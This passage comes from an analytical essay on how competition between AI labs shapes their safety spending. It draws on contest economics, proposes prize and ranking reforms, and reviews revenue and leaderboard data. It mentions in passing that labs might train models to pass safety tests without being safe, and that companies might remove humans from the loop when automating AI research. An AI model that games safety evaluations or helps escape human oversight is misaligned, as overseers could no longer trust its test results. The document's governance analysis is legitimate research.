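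Fudenberg and Koh's assumption currently fits the labs better, because the labs release one model after another and no release so far has ended the competition. But the preemption model would roughly describe a lab that believed its next system would be decisive. The preemption paper also predicts that reliable checks on each side's progress would ease the race while both sides are far from the finish, then set off a rush once a lagging side learned that its rival was about to deploy. Restraint might therefore fail when the AI systems are most dangerous.

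### Safety as a way to win

Labs may not need to restrain themselves if being safe helps them compete. Anthropic has long made this argument under the name "race to the top." Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stricter safeguards as its models became more capable, and to pausing training if the safeguards were not ready. A company post from the time, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, said the policy would make safety work the way to "unlock further scaling." If other labs adopted the same system, every lab that wanted a better model would have to solve the safety problems first.

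In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months, and that some companies had built filters like its own against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union had also begun to require such frameworks by law. This shows that one lab's policy can spread, but it is weaker evidence that competition spread it, since a lab might also publish a framework because it expects regulation. A published framework also does not show how much the lab spends on safety.

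A related claim is that customers pay for safety directly. Businesses that build on an AI model want it to be reliable, to keep their data private and not to embarrass them. Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei told WIRED that "no one says 'we want a less safe product,'" in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win over large businesses. Anthropic's models are also among the most capable, so its sales alone can't show how much of its success comes from safety.

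Adler's *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) grants that this pressure is real. When customers notice that a model is untrustworthy, the developer hurries to fix it, and once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to find one too. But Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every lab acts safely. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and a single careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. Adler therefore wants minimum safety practices for every lab as well as a race to the top.

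Customers also respond only to problems they can see. They notice made-up answers within days, but they cannot tell whether a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. Most of the victims of such a catastrophe would not be customers.

The two-lab example can be extended to show how this affects a budget. In this version, safety work has a visible part and a hidden part, each worth half as much to the lab as all safety work was before (so b is 0.5 for each). Customers give equal weight to capability and visible safety when they choose the winner.

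| What decides who wins | Capability | Visible safety | Hidden safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 75 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Capability and visible safety equally | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Nothing (the labs choose together) | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Because customers care about safety, the labs move 25 units from capability to visible safety. Total safety spending reaches the 50 units that the labs would choose together, but spending on hidden dangers stays at half of what they would choose. In practice the two kinds of safety overlap, and the more they do, the more the market helps. For instance, training a model to be honest may both please customers and make the model easier to control.

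Anthropic has found that a lab does not always gain from safety. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that the company rewrote its policy in 2026 mainly because it faced a collective action problem, since it would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards and others did not. Anthropic could manage the safeguards it had needed so far, but it expected that some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without help from other labs and governments.

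### When the laggard gives up

A runner who is a lap behind has little reason to sprint, and the leader can then slow down too. Economists call this the discouragement effect. If it applies to AI, a race with a clear leader should be safer than a close one.

In the two-lab example, suppose one lab has a head start that makes each unit it spends on capability count three times as much as its rival's. Each lab's chance of winning times its chance of losing is still the same, so both labs split their budgets the same way.

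| Decisiveness r | Capability spending when level | Capability spending with a head start | Leader's chance with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 71 | 75% |
| 2 | 83 | 71 | 90% |
| 5 | 92 | 54 | 99.6% |

A more decisive contest makes a close race worse but can make a lopsided one safer. In a lopsided race at r = 1, luck gives the laggard a reasonable chance, so it keeps trying and the leader has to respond. At r = 5, extra spending barely changes either lab's chance, and both go most of the way back to a 50–50 split. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in *Racing to Ruin*. As the contest becomes steeper, the incentive to develop further keeps rising for two level firms, but for a firm far ahead of its rival it rises and then falls.

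A trailing lab will also be discouraged only if competing requires some sacrifice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, development requires no direct sacrifice, so the follower always races until it catches up. This adds no danger in that model because only the leader's capability matters. In the two-lab example, each unit spent on capability is taken from safety, so a trailing lab with little chance of winning does better to spend it on safety.

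Whether rivals restrain themselves also depends on how harmful they think losing control of AI would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that can either pause development or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the leader is well ahead and both sides consider the loss of control very harmful, both pause. But if the laggard considers it less harmful, it may race because the leader has paused. Pausing reduces the leader's advantage and gives the laggard an opening, so the size of the lead limits how much the leader can slow down.

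The top labs mostly have little reason to give up the contest, because their scores are close and the lead changes hands often. Discouragement is more plausible for developers much further behind, but they may keep going if lower ranks still earn good money, which depends on how much of the reward goes to the leader.

### What rivals should know about each other

A lab has to know it is behind before it will give up, which suggests that labs should be open about their capabilities. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams badly want to avoid losing, disaster can be more likely if each knows the others' capabilities than if each knows only its own. Fudenberg and Koh, however, found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to pace themselves.

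Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, explain when the result from Armstrong and colleagues' model holds. They adapt the model to two states building a dangerous military technology and add luck, so the state with the higher score (capability minus safety) usually wins. A decisiveness parameter, m, sets how often it wins. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, and at m = 20 it wins about 88% of the time.

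When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, because cutting safety would hardly change who wins, while those that are close cut safety sharply. In Armstrong and colleagues' case, where luck plays no part in who wins, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, which measures how much it minds losing, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes every precaution, while one that is only 0.09 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of disaster if it wins.

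Secrecy also creates risk because weak states cut safety even when they are far behind. If luck plays a large part, they sometimes win and deploy a technology they have barely tested. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where e is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, secrecy is more dangerous than openness when m is below about 6 and less dangerous when m is higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Openness had the opposite effect in the space race. The Americans learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that they were a close second, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite program he had allowed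 to drift. These cases show how the mechanism might work, but they were chosen as illustrations and do not test it.

In all of these models, states choose their safety level once. Information can make them more or less tempted to cut corners, but no state can respond when it sees another do so. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can respond, and their restraint depends on this. In one version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys what it has built. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival finds out and starts racing too.

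In the earlier example with a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula puts the longest delay at which pacing can survive at about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a secret racer can build a lead that raises its profits by 84%. With a longer delay, each firm would rather cheat. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay, and below the lower cutoff it cannot survive even a very short one.

Both results can therefore be right, because they concern different uses of the same information. A lab that knows how close its rival is may be tempted to cut corners, but it can safely hold back if it knows the rival is keeping to an agreed pace. A report on a lab's latest internal model reveals both how close the lab is and whether it is keeping to that pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An evaluator could in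 principle confirm that a lab is keeping to the agreed pace without publishing how far ahead it is, which would keep most of the benefit of sharing information and remove some of the temptation to cut corners.

Faster detection helps only in some cases. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If detection is very slow, both may race forever because neither expects the other to notice in time that it has stopped. If the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, since each would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again. If trust is low enough, the firms never stop, however fast detection is.

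## The case for changing what first place is worth

A third position is that the customers, investors, journalists and publishers of rankings who create the prize for first place could reward labs differently. The first two positions take that prize as given.

In 1902, the English scientist Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between a winner and a runner-up, and proposed a ratio of three to one. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) points out that Galton never stated what the prizes were for. The purpose matters because most research on prizes is about how to maximize effort. For AI labs, effort in the contest is capability spending, so anyone who wants less of it has to treat a finding that a prize structure raises effort as a reason against that structure.

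The table below shows seven kinds of change to the base case of the two-lab example (P = 8), in which the labs would choose 50 and 50 if they decided together.

| Change | Capability and safety | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 and 25 | |
| Halve the prize for first place | 67 and 33 | Buyers, investors, journalists |
| Give the prize to the lab closest to a capability target of 50 | 50 and 50 | Funders, governments |
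| Make the lab that ranks last on safety lose 4 | 60 and 40 | Governments, buyers |
| Declare a tie unless one lab's result is three times the other's | 71 and 29 | Leaderboard operators |
| Require a safety floor of 40 | 60 and 40 | Governments, buyers, leaderboard operators, conferences |
| Count safety half as much as capability in the score | 60 and 40 | Leaderboard operators, buyers, governments |
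| Count safety as much as capability in the score | 50 and 50 | Leaderboard operators, buyers, governments |
| Agree to spend at most 50 on capability | 50 and 50 | The labs, with someone to check |

The size of each change is arbitrary, so the table can't rank the designs. They differ more in what the person applying them has to know and in how a lab could get around them.

### Shrinking or sharing the first prize

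In a contest between two labs, taking 4 from the winner's prize halves the gap between the prizes, and so does moving 2 from the winner to the loser. Either change reduces each lab's spending on capability from 75 to 67.

With three labs, the two changes can have different effects. Moving money to second place opens a new gap between second and third, and labs may work harder to avoid coming last. In Moldovanu and Sela's model, contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', and whoever makes the most effort wins. A single first prize draws out the most effort if each unit of effort is no harder than the one before, but several prizes may do better if each unit is harder. A second prize makes the ablest contestants try less hard, but it encourages those of middling ability, who are more likely to win it. When each unit of effort is harder than the last, the effort gained from the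 middling contestants can outweigh the effort lost from the ablest.

In the lab example, each unit taken from safety hurts more than the last, so sharing the prize might slow the leader while speeding up the labs behind it. That would be a bad trade if, as in Polborn's model, the most reckless lab determines the danger for everyone.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) shows that making prizes more unequal always discourages effort when the contestants are identical and know it, each unit of effort costs more than the one before, the total prize money is fixed, and the highest effort always wins. Under these conditions, flattening the prizes would speed up capability work.

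Under these conditions, labs can't settle on one level of effort, because a rival that knew the level could win by spending slightly more. Each lab therefore varies its effort unpredictably, and competition continues until the expected cost of taking part equals the expected prize. When the winner takes everything, middling effort is rarely worthwhile, so contestants tend to go to extremes. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) compares this to swinging for the fences in baseball. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, alternating between extremes costs more than steady effort with the same average, so the same total spending buys less effort.

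Luck can reverse this result. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) studies tournaments in which identical contestants have rising costs and their results depend on effort and luck. If luck has thin tails, so extreme luck is very rare, the leading contestants usually finish close together. A single first prize then draws out the most effort, because a little more effort often changes who wins. If luck follows a power law, the winner is usually far ahead, and a little more effort rarely changes that. Contestants lower down are closer together, so paying everyone except the one who finishes last gives the strongest incentive.

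The next table adds a third identical lab to the example and shows each lab's capability spending. The first two rows add luck to the logarithm of that spending. The first uses Tullock's formula with r = 1, in which luck is thin-tailed, and the second uses one of Drugov and Ryvkin's power laws. The last row has no luck and shows average spending, because the labs vary what they spend in that case.

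| Luck | 8 for first place | 4 each for first and second | 4 for first place, nothing for second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-tailed | 74 | 68 | 65 |
| Power law | 70 | 75 | 63 |
| None | 89 | 95 | 84 |

Shrinking the first prize lowers capability spending in every row, but sharing it does so only in the first row. The last row is the least realistic, because results in AI research depend partly on luck. Of the other two, the first seems closer to the current rankings, because the top models on Epoch's index have often been close together, and power-law luck would usually leave the leader well ahead. A race to make one breakthrough could look more like the second row.

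Two other results weaken the objection that sharing speeds up capability work. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) relaxes Fang and colleagues' assumption that contestants know one another's abilities. When costs are constant or falling, even a little uncertainty makes a single first prize draw out the most effort. When costs rise, the effect of sharing depends on how common high-ability contestants are, so the objection can hold, but not always.

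Contestants can also choose how much to rely on luck. Kim and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a railway company's contest for the best locomotive. One entrant, Cycloped, was powered by a horse and fairly predictable. Another, Novelty, was a new kind of engine that might achieve unprecedented power or fail spectacularly. The winner, Rocket, combined several recent innovations. When contestants can choose both their effort and their risk, a single first prize draws out the most effort for a wide range of costs. The 2023 draft showed that if costs always rise, dividing the prize differently has no effect on effort. Sharing the prize would then do no harm, but it would not slow the race.

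Narrowing the gap between prizes might produce results sooner, even if contestants try no harder. *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes* (Suzuki, 2010) models contestants who choose between a safe and a risky method of solving a problem. Giving everything to the winner can lead too many of them to choose the risky method, which delays a solution. More even prizes lead to a better mix of methods and a quicker solution. A similar change could therefore speed up AI progress by keeping too many labs from betting on risky methods.

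Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a second prize for a different purpose. They want governments to reward advanced AI that falls short of AGI, and their model predicts that this would increase investment in the race. A team that spends x against a rival's y builds AGI with probability

a × x / (b + x + y).

Each team tries to maximize its chance of building AGI, which is worth 1, without expecting a loss. Unless teams are equally competitive, only the strongest takes part. It invests a/c − b units, where a is the highest chance of success its technology allows, b reflects the difficulty of the research, and c is the cost of each unit. A second prize worth α, which the team can win with a probability of at most d, raises its investment to (a + αd)/c − b units.

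Suppose a = 0.5, b = 0.1, c = 1, α = 0.25 and d = 0.4. The second prize then raises investment from 0.4 to 0.5 and the team's chance of building AGI from 40% to about 42%. Investment rises because the second prize is added without reducing the first. Naudé and Dimitri expect the extra research to improve the quality of AGI, but acknowledge that a higher chance of building it makes public control more urgent. The formula also doesn't direct any of the extra money to safety.

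Anyone who wants to make first place worth less has to know whether a change shrinks the total prize or moves part of it to lower-ranked labs. A news site that stops reporting one-point leads shrinks the prize, because the attention the leader loses does not have to go to another lab. A company that splits its AI budget among three suppliers moves part of the prize to lower-ranked labs. Moving the prize probably reduces capability spending too, but this is less certain than when the prize shrinks.

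### Rewarding a target

A contestant can improve its chance of winning by working harder or by taking more risk. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) showed that when contestants can do both, a Lazear–Rosen tournament leads to too much risk and little effort. In the earlier example of two workers, doubling the standard deviation of luck halved their effort. Both workers benefit from the added randomness because each saves about 300 in effort costs and still has an even chance of winning.

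The prediction of Hvide's model depends on contestants judging their chances correctly. According to *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), contestants who overestimate their ability may take less risk than the model predicts, because each believes it is the favorite and does not want luck to upset the result.

Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the contestant with the most moderate result. Taking risks then makes it harder to win, so contestants take little risk and work hard. For AI labs, the prize could go to the lab that lands closest to a set level of capability. In the two-lab example, suppose the target is 50 and luck is as likely to push a result up as down. A lab that spends more than 50 on capability then reduces its chance of winning and neglects its own interest in safety, so both labs spend 50 on capability and 50 on safety.

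This works only if the organizer knows the right target and keeps it up to date. If the target were 90, the prize would lead both labs to spend more on capability than they would jointly choose. A lab could also submit a moderate model for the prize while keeping a stronger one for its own use or for customers who pay more. And if the prize went to the first lab to reach the target, the labs would compete on speed instead.

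A prize can also have several thresholds. Moldovanu and Sela mention the British Longitude Act of 1714, which offered £10,000, £15,000 or £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude, depending on how accurate the method was. An inventor who met the strictest standard would win no more money for greater accuracy. A funder could pay for an AI system that solves a specific medical problem, with no bonus for being more capable than the problem requires.

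### Penalizing last place

A penalty for coming last can also discourage risk, because taking more risk makes both first and last place more likely. When the winner takes everything, second and last place both get nothing, so contestants have little reason to fear a bad result. Gilpatric (2009) showed in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* that an organizer who rewards first place and penalizes last place can control effort and risk separately.

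With three contestants and symmetric luck, the incentive to work depends on the gap between the first and last prizes. The incentive to take risks depends on whether the gap between first and second is larger than the gap between second and last. An organizer who pays 210, 120 and 30 gives contestants no reason to add risk, since both of these gaps are 90. If the organizer pays 360 to the winner and nothing to the others, adding risk is attractive because a contestant who would otherwise come second loses no money by falling to last.

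In *Grind or Gamble?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) tested different ways of dividing prize money in an experiment. Participants competed in groups of three for 360 Danish crowns and could pay to raise their average result, its spread or both. Theory predicted an effort of 30 when the winner took everything, against 18 when first and second place each received 180. In practice, participants in the winner-take-all scheme bought a lot of risk without making significantly more effort, and it was the least popular scheme. Splitting the prize equally between first and second place produced fairly high effort and little risk-taking. Participants who made the most effort also tended to take the most risk, so excluding risk-takers might also exclude the most productive contestants.

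People's feelings about rank also seem to encourage risk-taking just below first place. Shechter and Hardisty, in *Preferences for rank in competition*, asked more than 3,000 people about hypothetical competitions. Those in second place tended to prefer gambles, while those in second-to-last place tended to avoid them.

For AI labs, though, a penalty for ranking last on capability would make matters worse. With two labs, the one that doesn't win comes last, so a penalty of 4 raises the stakes from 8 to 12 and moves the split from 75 and 25 to 80 and 20. The penalty has to apply to safety instead. Suppose each lab's chance of avoiding last place on safety follows Tullock's formula with r = 1, using safety spending. The penalty L then adds L/4 to the pull of safety, and the split becomes

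x/s = (P/4 + v)/(L/4 + b).

A penalty of 4 gives 60 and 40, and a penalty of 8 gives 50 and 50. A government could impose the penalty as a fine, or large customers could impose it by refusing to buy from the lab ranked last. *Carrots and Sticks* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2008) identifies conditions under which punishing the bottom produces more effort than rewarding the top, even when punishment is costly. Whether those conditions hold depends on how ability is distributed among the contestants.

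Even if every lab is safe, the one that ranks last is still penalized. With many labs, the penalty also gives little incentive to a lab comfortably in the middle of the ranking. But it does put pressure on the least careful lab, which is useful if any lab's carelessness could harm everyone.

### Broad grades instead of exact ranks

Leaderboard operators can reduce the value of a small lead without controlling any money. They could replace numbered ranks with broad grades, for instance by giving the same grade to the leader and every model statistically tied with it.

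Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007) and Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) studied contests in which people care about status. Drugov and Ryvkin use a similar measure, in which a contestant's status is the number of contestants in lower grades minus the number in higher ones. With six labs and exact ranks, status runs from +5 for first place to −5 for last, in steps of 2. If the top three labs share one grade and the bottom three share another, each lab in the top grade has a status of +3 and each lab in the bottom grade has −3. First place is then worth the same as third, and third is worth 6 more than fourth.

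If each point of status is worth 1 to a lab and the other values in the example stay the same, each of the six labs spends 78 on capability under exact ranks and 74 under two grades of three labs each. The difference is small because the grades move much of the pressure from the top of the ranking to the boundary between third and fourth.

The boundary between grades has to be in the right place. In the 2007 model, the grades that produce the most effort always put the best contestant alone at the top. Drugov and Ryvkin find that when luck follows a power law, effort is instead highest when the top grade includes everyone except the last contestant. A ranking operator who gave every lab but the last an A could therefore increase the effort that labs put into capability.

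Treating close results as ties has a similar limit. In the two-lab example, suppose the labs split the prize unless one lab's measured result is at least three times the other's. Half of all contests between equal labs would then end in a tie, yet each lab's capability spending would fall only from 75 to 71. A lab would no longer gain the whole prize by finishing slightly ahead, but spending more could now turn a clear loss into a tie, or a tie into a clear win.

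Grades are also easy to undo. If an operator publishes the scores behind them, a journalist can use them to rank the models again. If the operator hides the scores, readers may prefer a site that still names a winner. Broad grades make the most sense where the exact order is mostly noise, as when Arena's leader was ahead by less than the margin of error.

### Requiring or scoring safety

The changes so far, except for the penalty on the least safe lab, make winning on capability less valuable. An organizer can also make safety a condition of winning. Both labs in the example would like to spend only 25 on safety, but under a safety floor of 40 they have to spend 40, which leaves 60 for capability.

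The floor can work even if only a small part of the prize depends on meeting it. If the other lab complies, a lab that ignores the floor and spends about 75 on capability gains only about 0.2 units. Excluding it from 0.4 units of the 8-unit prize is therefore enough to make it comply. For a floor of 50, excluding it from about 0.9 units is enough. A large customer or a popular leaderboard could therefore have an effect even though it controls only a small share of the rewards. A leaderboard could refuse to list models that haven't undergone certain safety tests, and a conference could require the same tests from authors who report a new record.

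Both figures are valid only if the organizer can see what a lab spends on safety. In practice it would have to check tests and procedures instead, and a lab might formally comply while spending little on safety. A floor also gives a lab no reason to do more than the minimum, and it can become irrelevant as labs grow. If each lab's budget doubled to 200 while the prize stayed the same, both would spend 150 on capability and 50 on safety, so a floor of 40 would have no effect.

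Counting safety in the score rewards every additional unit of safety work. Suppose the winner depends on x × s^w, where w is the weight on safety relative to capability. Moving a unit from safety to capability still helps a lab through x, but now hurts it through s. The split becomes

x/s = (P/4 + v)/(wP/4 + b).

At w = 0.5, the ratio is 3/2, so the labs spend 60 and 40. At w = 1, it is 3/3, and they spend 50 and 50.

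An organizer who chooses w = b/v gets the split that the labs would choose together, however large the prize is. This is an advantage over shrinking the prize, which reduces overinvestment in capability but removes it only if the prize disappears. But the organizer has to know how much the labs value safety and capability apart from the prize. People who might be harmed by an accident could want a weight higher than b/v. At w = 1.5, the labs would spend about 43 on capability and 57 on safety.

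The result also assumes that the score measures safety accurately. A lab could instead spend part of its budget on looking safe, for instance by training its model to pass the tests used in the ranking. The next table keeps w at 1 and varies the share of that weight that rewards real safety work, while the rest rewards looking safe.

| Share of the safety weight that rewards real work | Capability | Real safety | Looking safe |
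|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Half | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| A quarter | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| None | 50 | 17 | 33 |

With no safety score, real safety spending is 25, so a score that puts less than a quarter of its safety weight on real work makes the labs less safe than having no score. Capability spending falls to 50 in every row, so an observer who looked only at the labs' reported budgets would see no difference between the rows. Some organizations already publish safety rankings, but whether and how labs respond to them is an empirical question.

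Governments could also reward safety through taxes. Naudé and Dimitri propose taxing the prize for AGI at a rate of 1 − f, where f is the government's rating of the system's friendliness, from 0 to 1. With the values used earlier, a team that expects a rating of 1 invests 0.4, a team that expects 0.5 invests 0.15, and a team that expects 0.2 or less stays out. But the tax gives a team a reason to do safety work only if that work improves its rating. Rating a finished system may also come too late if the system is dangerous to build or test.

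Their other proposal is for governments to buy AI innovation and require developers to build in certain constraints. Large private buyers could do the same in their contracts, by excluding suppliers below a minimum standard or by weighing safety alongside price and capability. A buyer can do this even if leaderboards and rival buyers don't change. But a buyer that chooses a safe model over a more capable one bears the full loss of capability, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so buyers face a weaker version of the labs' own problem.

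### Agreeing to spend less

Contestants can also agree to compete less hard for the same prize. Frank and Cook, in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), call these "positional arms control agreements." For instance, a limit on the number of players on a team's roster reduces costs for every team in a league, and one of them still wins.

In the two-lab example, a cap of 50 on capability spending gives both labs the outcome they would choose together. But each lab would gain about 0.5 by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. A penalty slightly above 0.5 would deter a lab that is certain to be caught, but if the chance of being caught is 50%, the penalty has to be twice as large. Someone also has to measure capability spending, which a lab could disguise as safety research or move to a partner company.

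A less ambitious agreement is easier to keep. With a cap of 60, a lab would gain only about 0.2 by cheating, and the labs would still get 86% of the benefit of the stricter agreement. The first units moved from capability to safety matter most, because safety budgets start out very small.

While budgets are fixed, a cap of 60 on capability and a floor of 40 on safety have the same effect. When a lab raises more money, a floor lets it put all the new money into capability, while a cap requires it to spend the money on safety or leave it unspent. A cap is therefore the stronger limit in a growing industry, but it also harms customers more, because it delays useful models along with dangerous ones. Customers have no say when labs negotiate such a cap, which is one reason competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Labs outside the agreement could also take first place from those that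 keep to it.

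## How much of the reward goes to the leading lab

The case that competition makes labs underfund safety depends on first place being worth much more than second. In the two-lab example, each lab overinvests in capability by 25 units if coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, but by only 10 if it is worth 2 more. A lab in first place may gain sales and prestige with investors, recruits and journalists. It might also gain a lasting advantage if it reaches much stronger AI before anyone else. There is good public data on sales but very little on prestige, and nobody can observe a lasting advantage yet.

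### Sales

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn roughly half of generative AI revenue, based on figures in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It puts OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) at over $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion, and it cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole market. Among 34 leading AI startups, a group that excludes giants such as Google, the two take 89% of revenue, according to an analysis by The Information that The Decoder summarized in June.

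The lead has changed hands between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the gap has narrowed. The table uses You and Bye's figures, in billions of dollars a year. OpenAI's first two figures are the combined total minus Anthropic's revenue.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 5.5 | 1 | 85% |
| Start of 2026 | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| August 2026 | 40 | 65 | 62% |

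OpenAI had more than five times Anthropic's revenue at the start of 2025. It lost the lead about a year and a half later, even though its revenue tripled in the year to August 2026. The companies also report revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The two companies' revenues would be equal if this difference accounted for $25 billion, or 38%, of Anthropic's figure.

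Sales did not follow the overall capability ranking either. In Epoch AI's scores for models released up to June 2026, OpenAI ranked first from December 2025 through the spring, when Anthropic caught up in revenue. The Decoder attributes Anthropic's rise largely to its coding tools, which suggests that being best at something businesses pay for was worth more than ranking first overall.

Revenue drops steeply below second place. You and Bye found that every other company devoted to developing models, such as Mistral, was earning less than $1 billion a year when last measured. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Yet the technical gap is small. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best closed models with the best open-weight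 models, many of them Chinese, which anyone can download and run. The open models were four months behind on average, or 8 points on Epoch's index. Giving models away explains part of the revenue gap, since a developer that does so may earn nothing when other companies run its model.

If rewards drop off mainly below the leading group, labs compete to stay in that group, and the pressure can be almost as strong. In the earlier six-lab calculation, giving the top three labs the same grade and the bottom three a lower one reduced each lab's capability spending only from 78 to 74.

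Falling prices add to the pressure. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75% score on a PhD-level science exam, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

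At a 13-fold annual decline, the price of matching a given model falls by 29% in seven weeks and by more than half in four months. If a lab stopped improving its models, its rivals would soon offer equivalent ones for very little. Epoch AI similarly concluded from how quickly open models catch up that a company has to keep developing better models or compete on other services, such as integrations. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leading labs' own models also get cheaper at each level of ability, so open models threaten them less than it appears.

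*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the latest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold. The leading labs' revenue suggests that many customers are willing to pay the higher cost.

It is less clear how easily those customers would leave. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, argues that vendor loyalty and subscriptions have limited appeal when prices fall so fast. If so, sales should respond strongly to rank, because customers can switch to whichever lab leads. But this is an opinion, and revenue totals can't confirm it because they don't show how many customers changed labs or use several models at once. The two labs' combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, so Anthropic could have overtaken OpenAI without taking many customers from it.

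### Turnover at the top

First place is also worth less if a lab holds it only briefly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2's record within about a week, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described the two as the top models on the index. Older models fall quickly in the rankings. GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 models at its release in December 2025 and has since dropped to 44th of 242, according to its page on Epoch AI's website.

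The count of 17 overstates how often labs replace one another. Epoch treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when it is within the margin of error, and it counts models instead of companies. By Epoch's scores, four OpenAI models held first place one after another between December 2025 and April 2026, so the leading model changed three times without a change of lab.

Rank can also change faster than the labs' real positions. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Fable 5.2's five-point lead over the previous record was equal to about four months of progress. OpenAI closed that gap within a week. Presumably it already had a model of similar ability close to release, and Anthropic's lead looked large because Anthropic released first.

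Short leads make each win less valuable, but they also put a lab that delays at a disadvantage. If a lab held back a new model for three months of extra testing, the top model would, at the median, change almost twice in that time.

### Prestige

Labs want to be seen as first. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra presents it as the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world. But there is little evidence that taking first place raises a lab's share price or brings it funding or recruits.

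Releases can move markets. A news item listed with The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges* reported that shares of financial services companies were hurt by a new Anthropic model, which Anthropic had said would be better at tasks such as financial analysis. Investors were reacting to what the model might do to other businesses, not rewarding Anthropic for its rank. The Decoder reports that investors such as Sequoia believe most of the value in AI lies with companies that make models. That belief might help all the leading labs raise money, whichever is first.

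Release dates are weak evidence that labs respond to one another. In Epoch's data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The models' scores are 0.3 points apart, and Anthropic would have taken first place without OpenAI's release. In April, six developers released major models within nine days. Labs may time their releases to deny rivals a lead, but with so many models released each year, some releases will coincide by chance.

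A better test would compare labs that narrowly took first place with labs that narrowly missed it. Because the rankings are noisy, these labs should be about equally capable, so any later difference in funding, hiring or share price would probably come from the rank itself. No one seems to have run this test on AI labs.

### Whether one lab could pull away

The largest possible prize would go to a lab whose AI became good enough at AI research to widen its lead. Better models would speed up the work on even better models, and rivals without them would fall further behind. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies have strong reasons to take humans out of the loop, because they stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating first.

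AI already does part of the work of AI research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May that AI can automate a major component of it and speeds up everyone who works on it (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that by October, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming. But in October, Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research.

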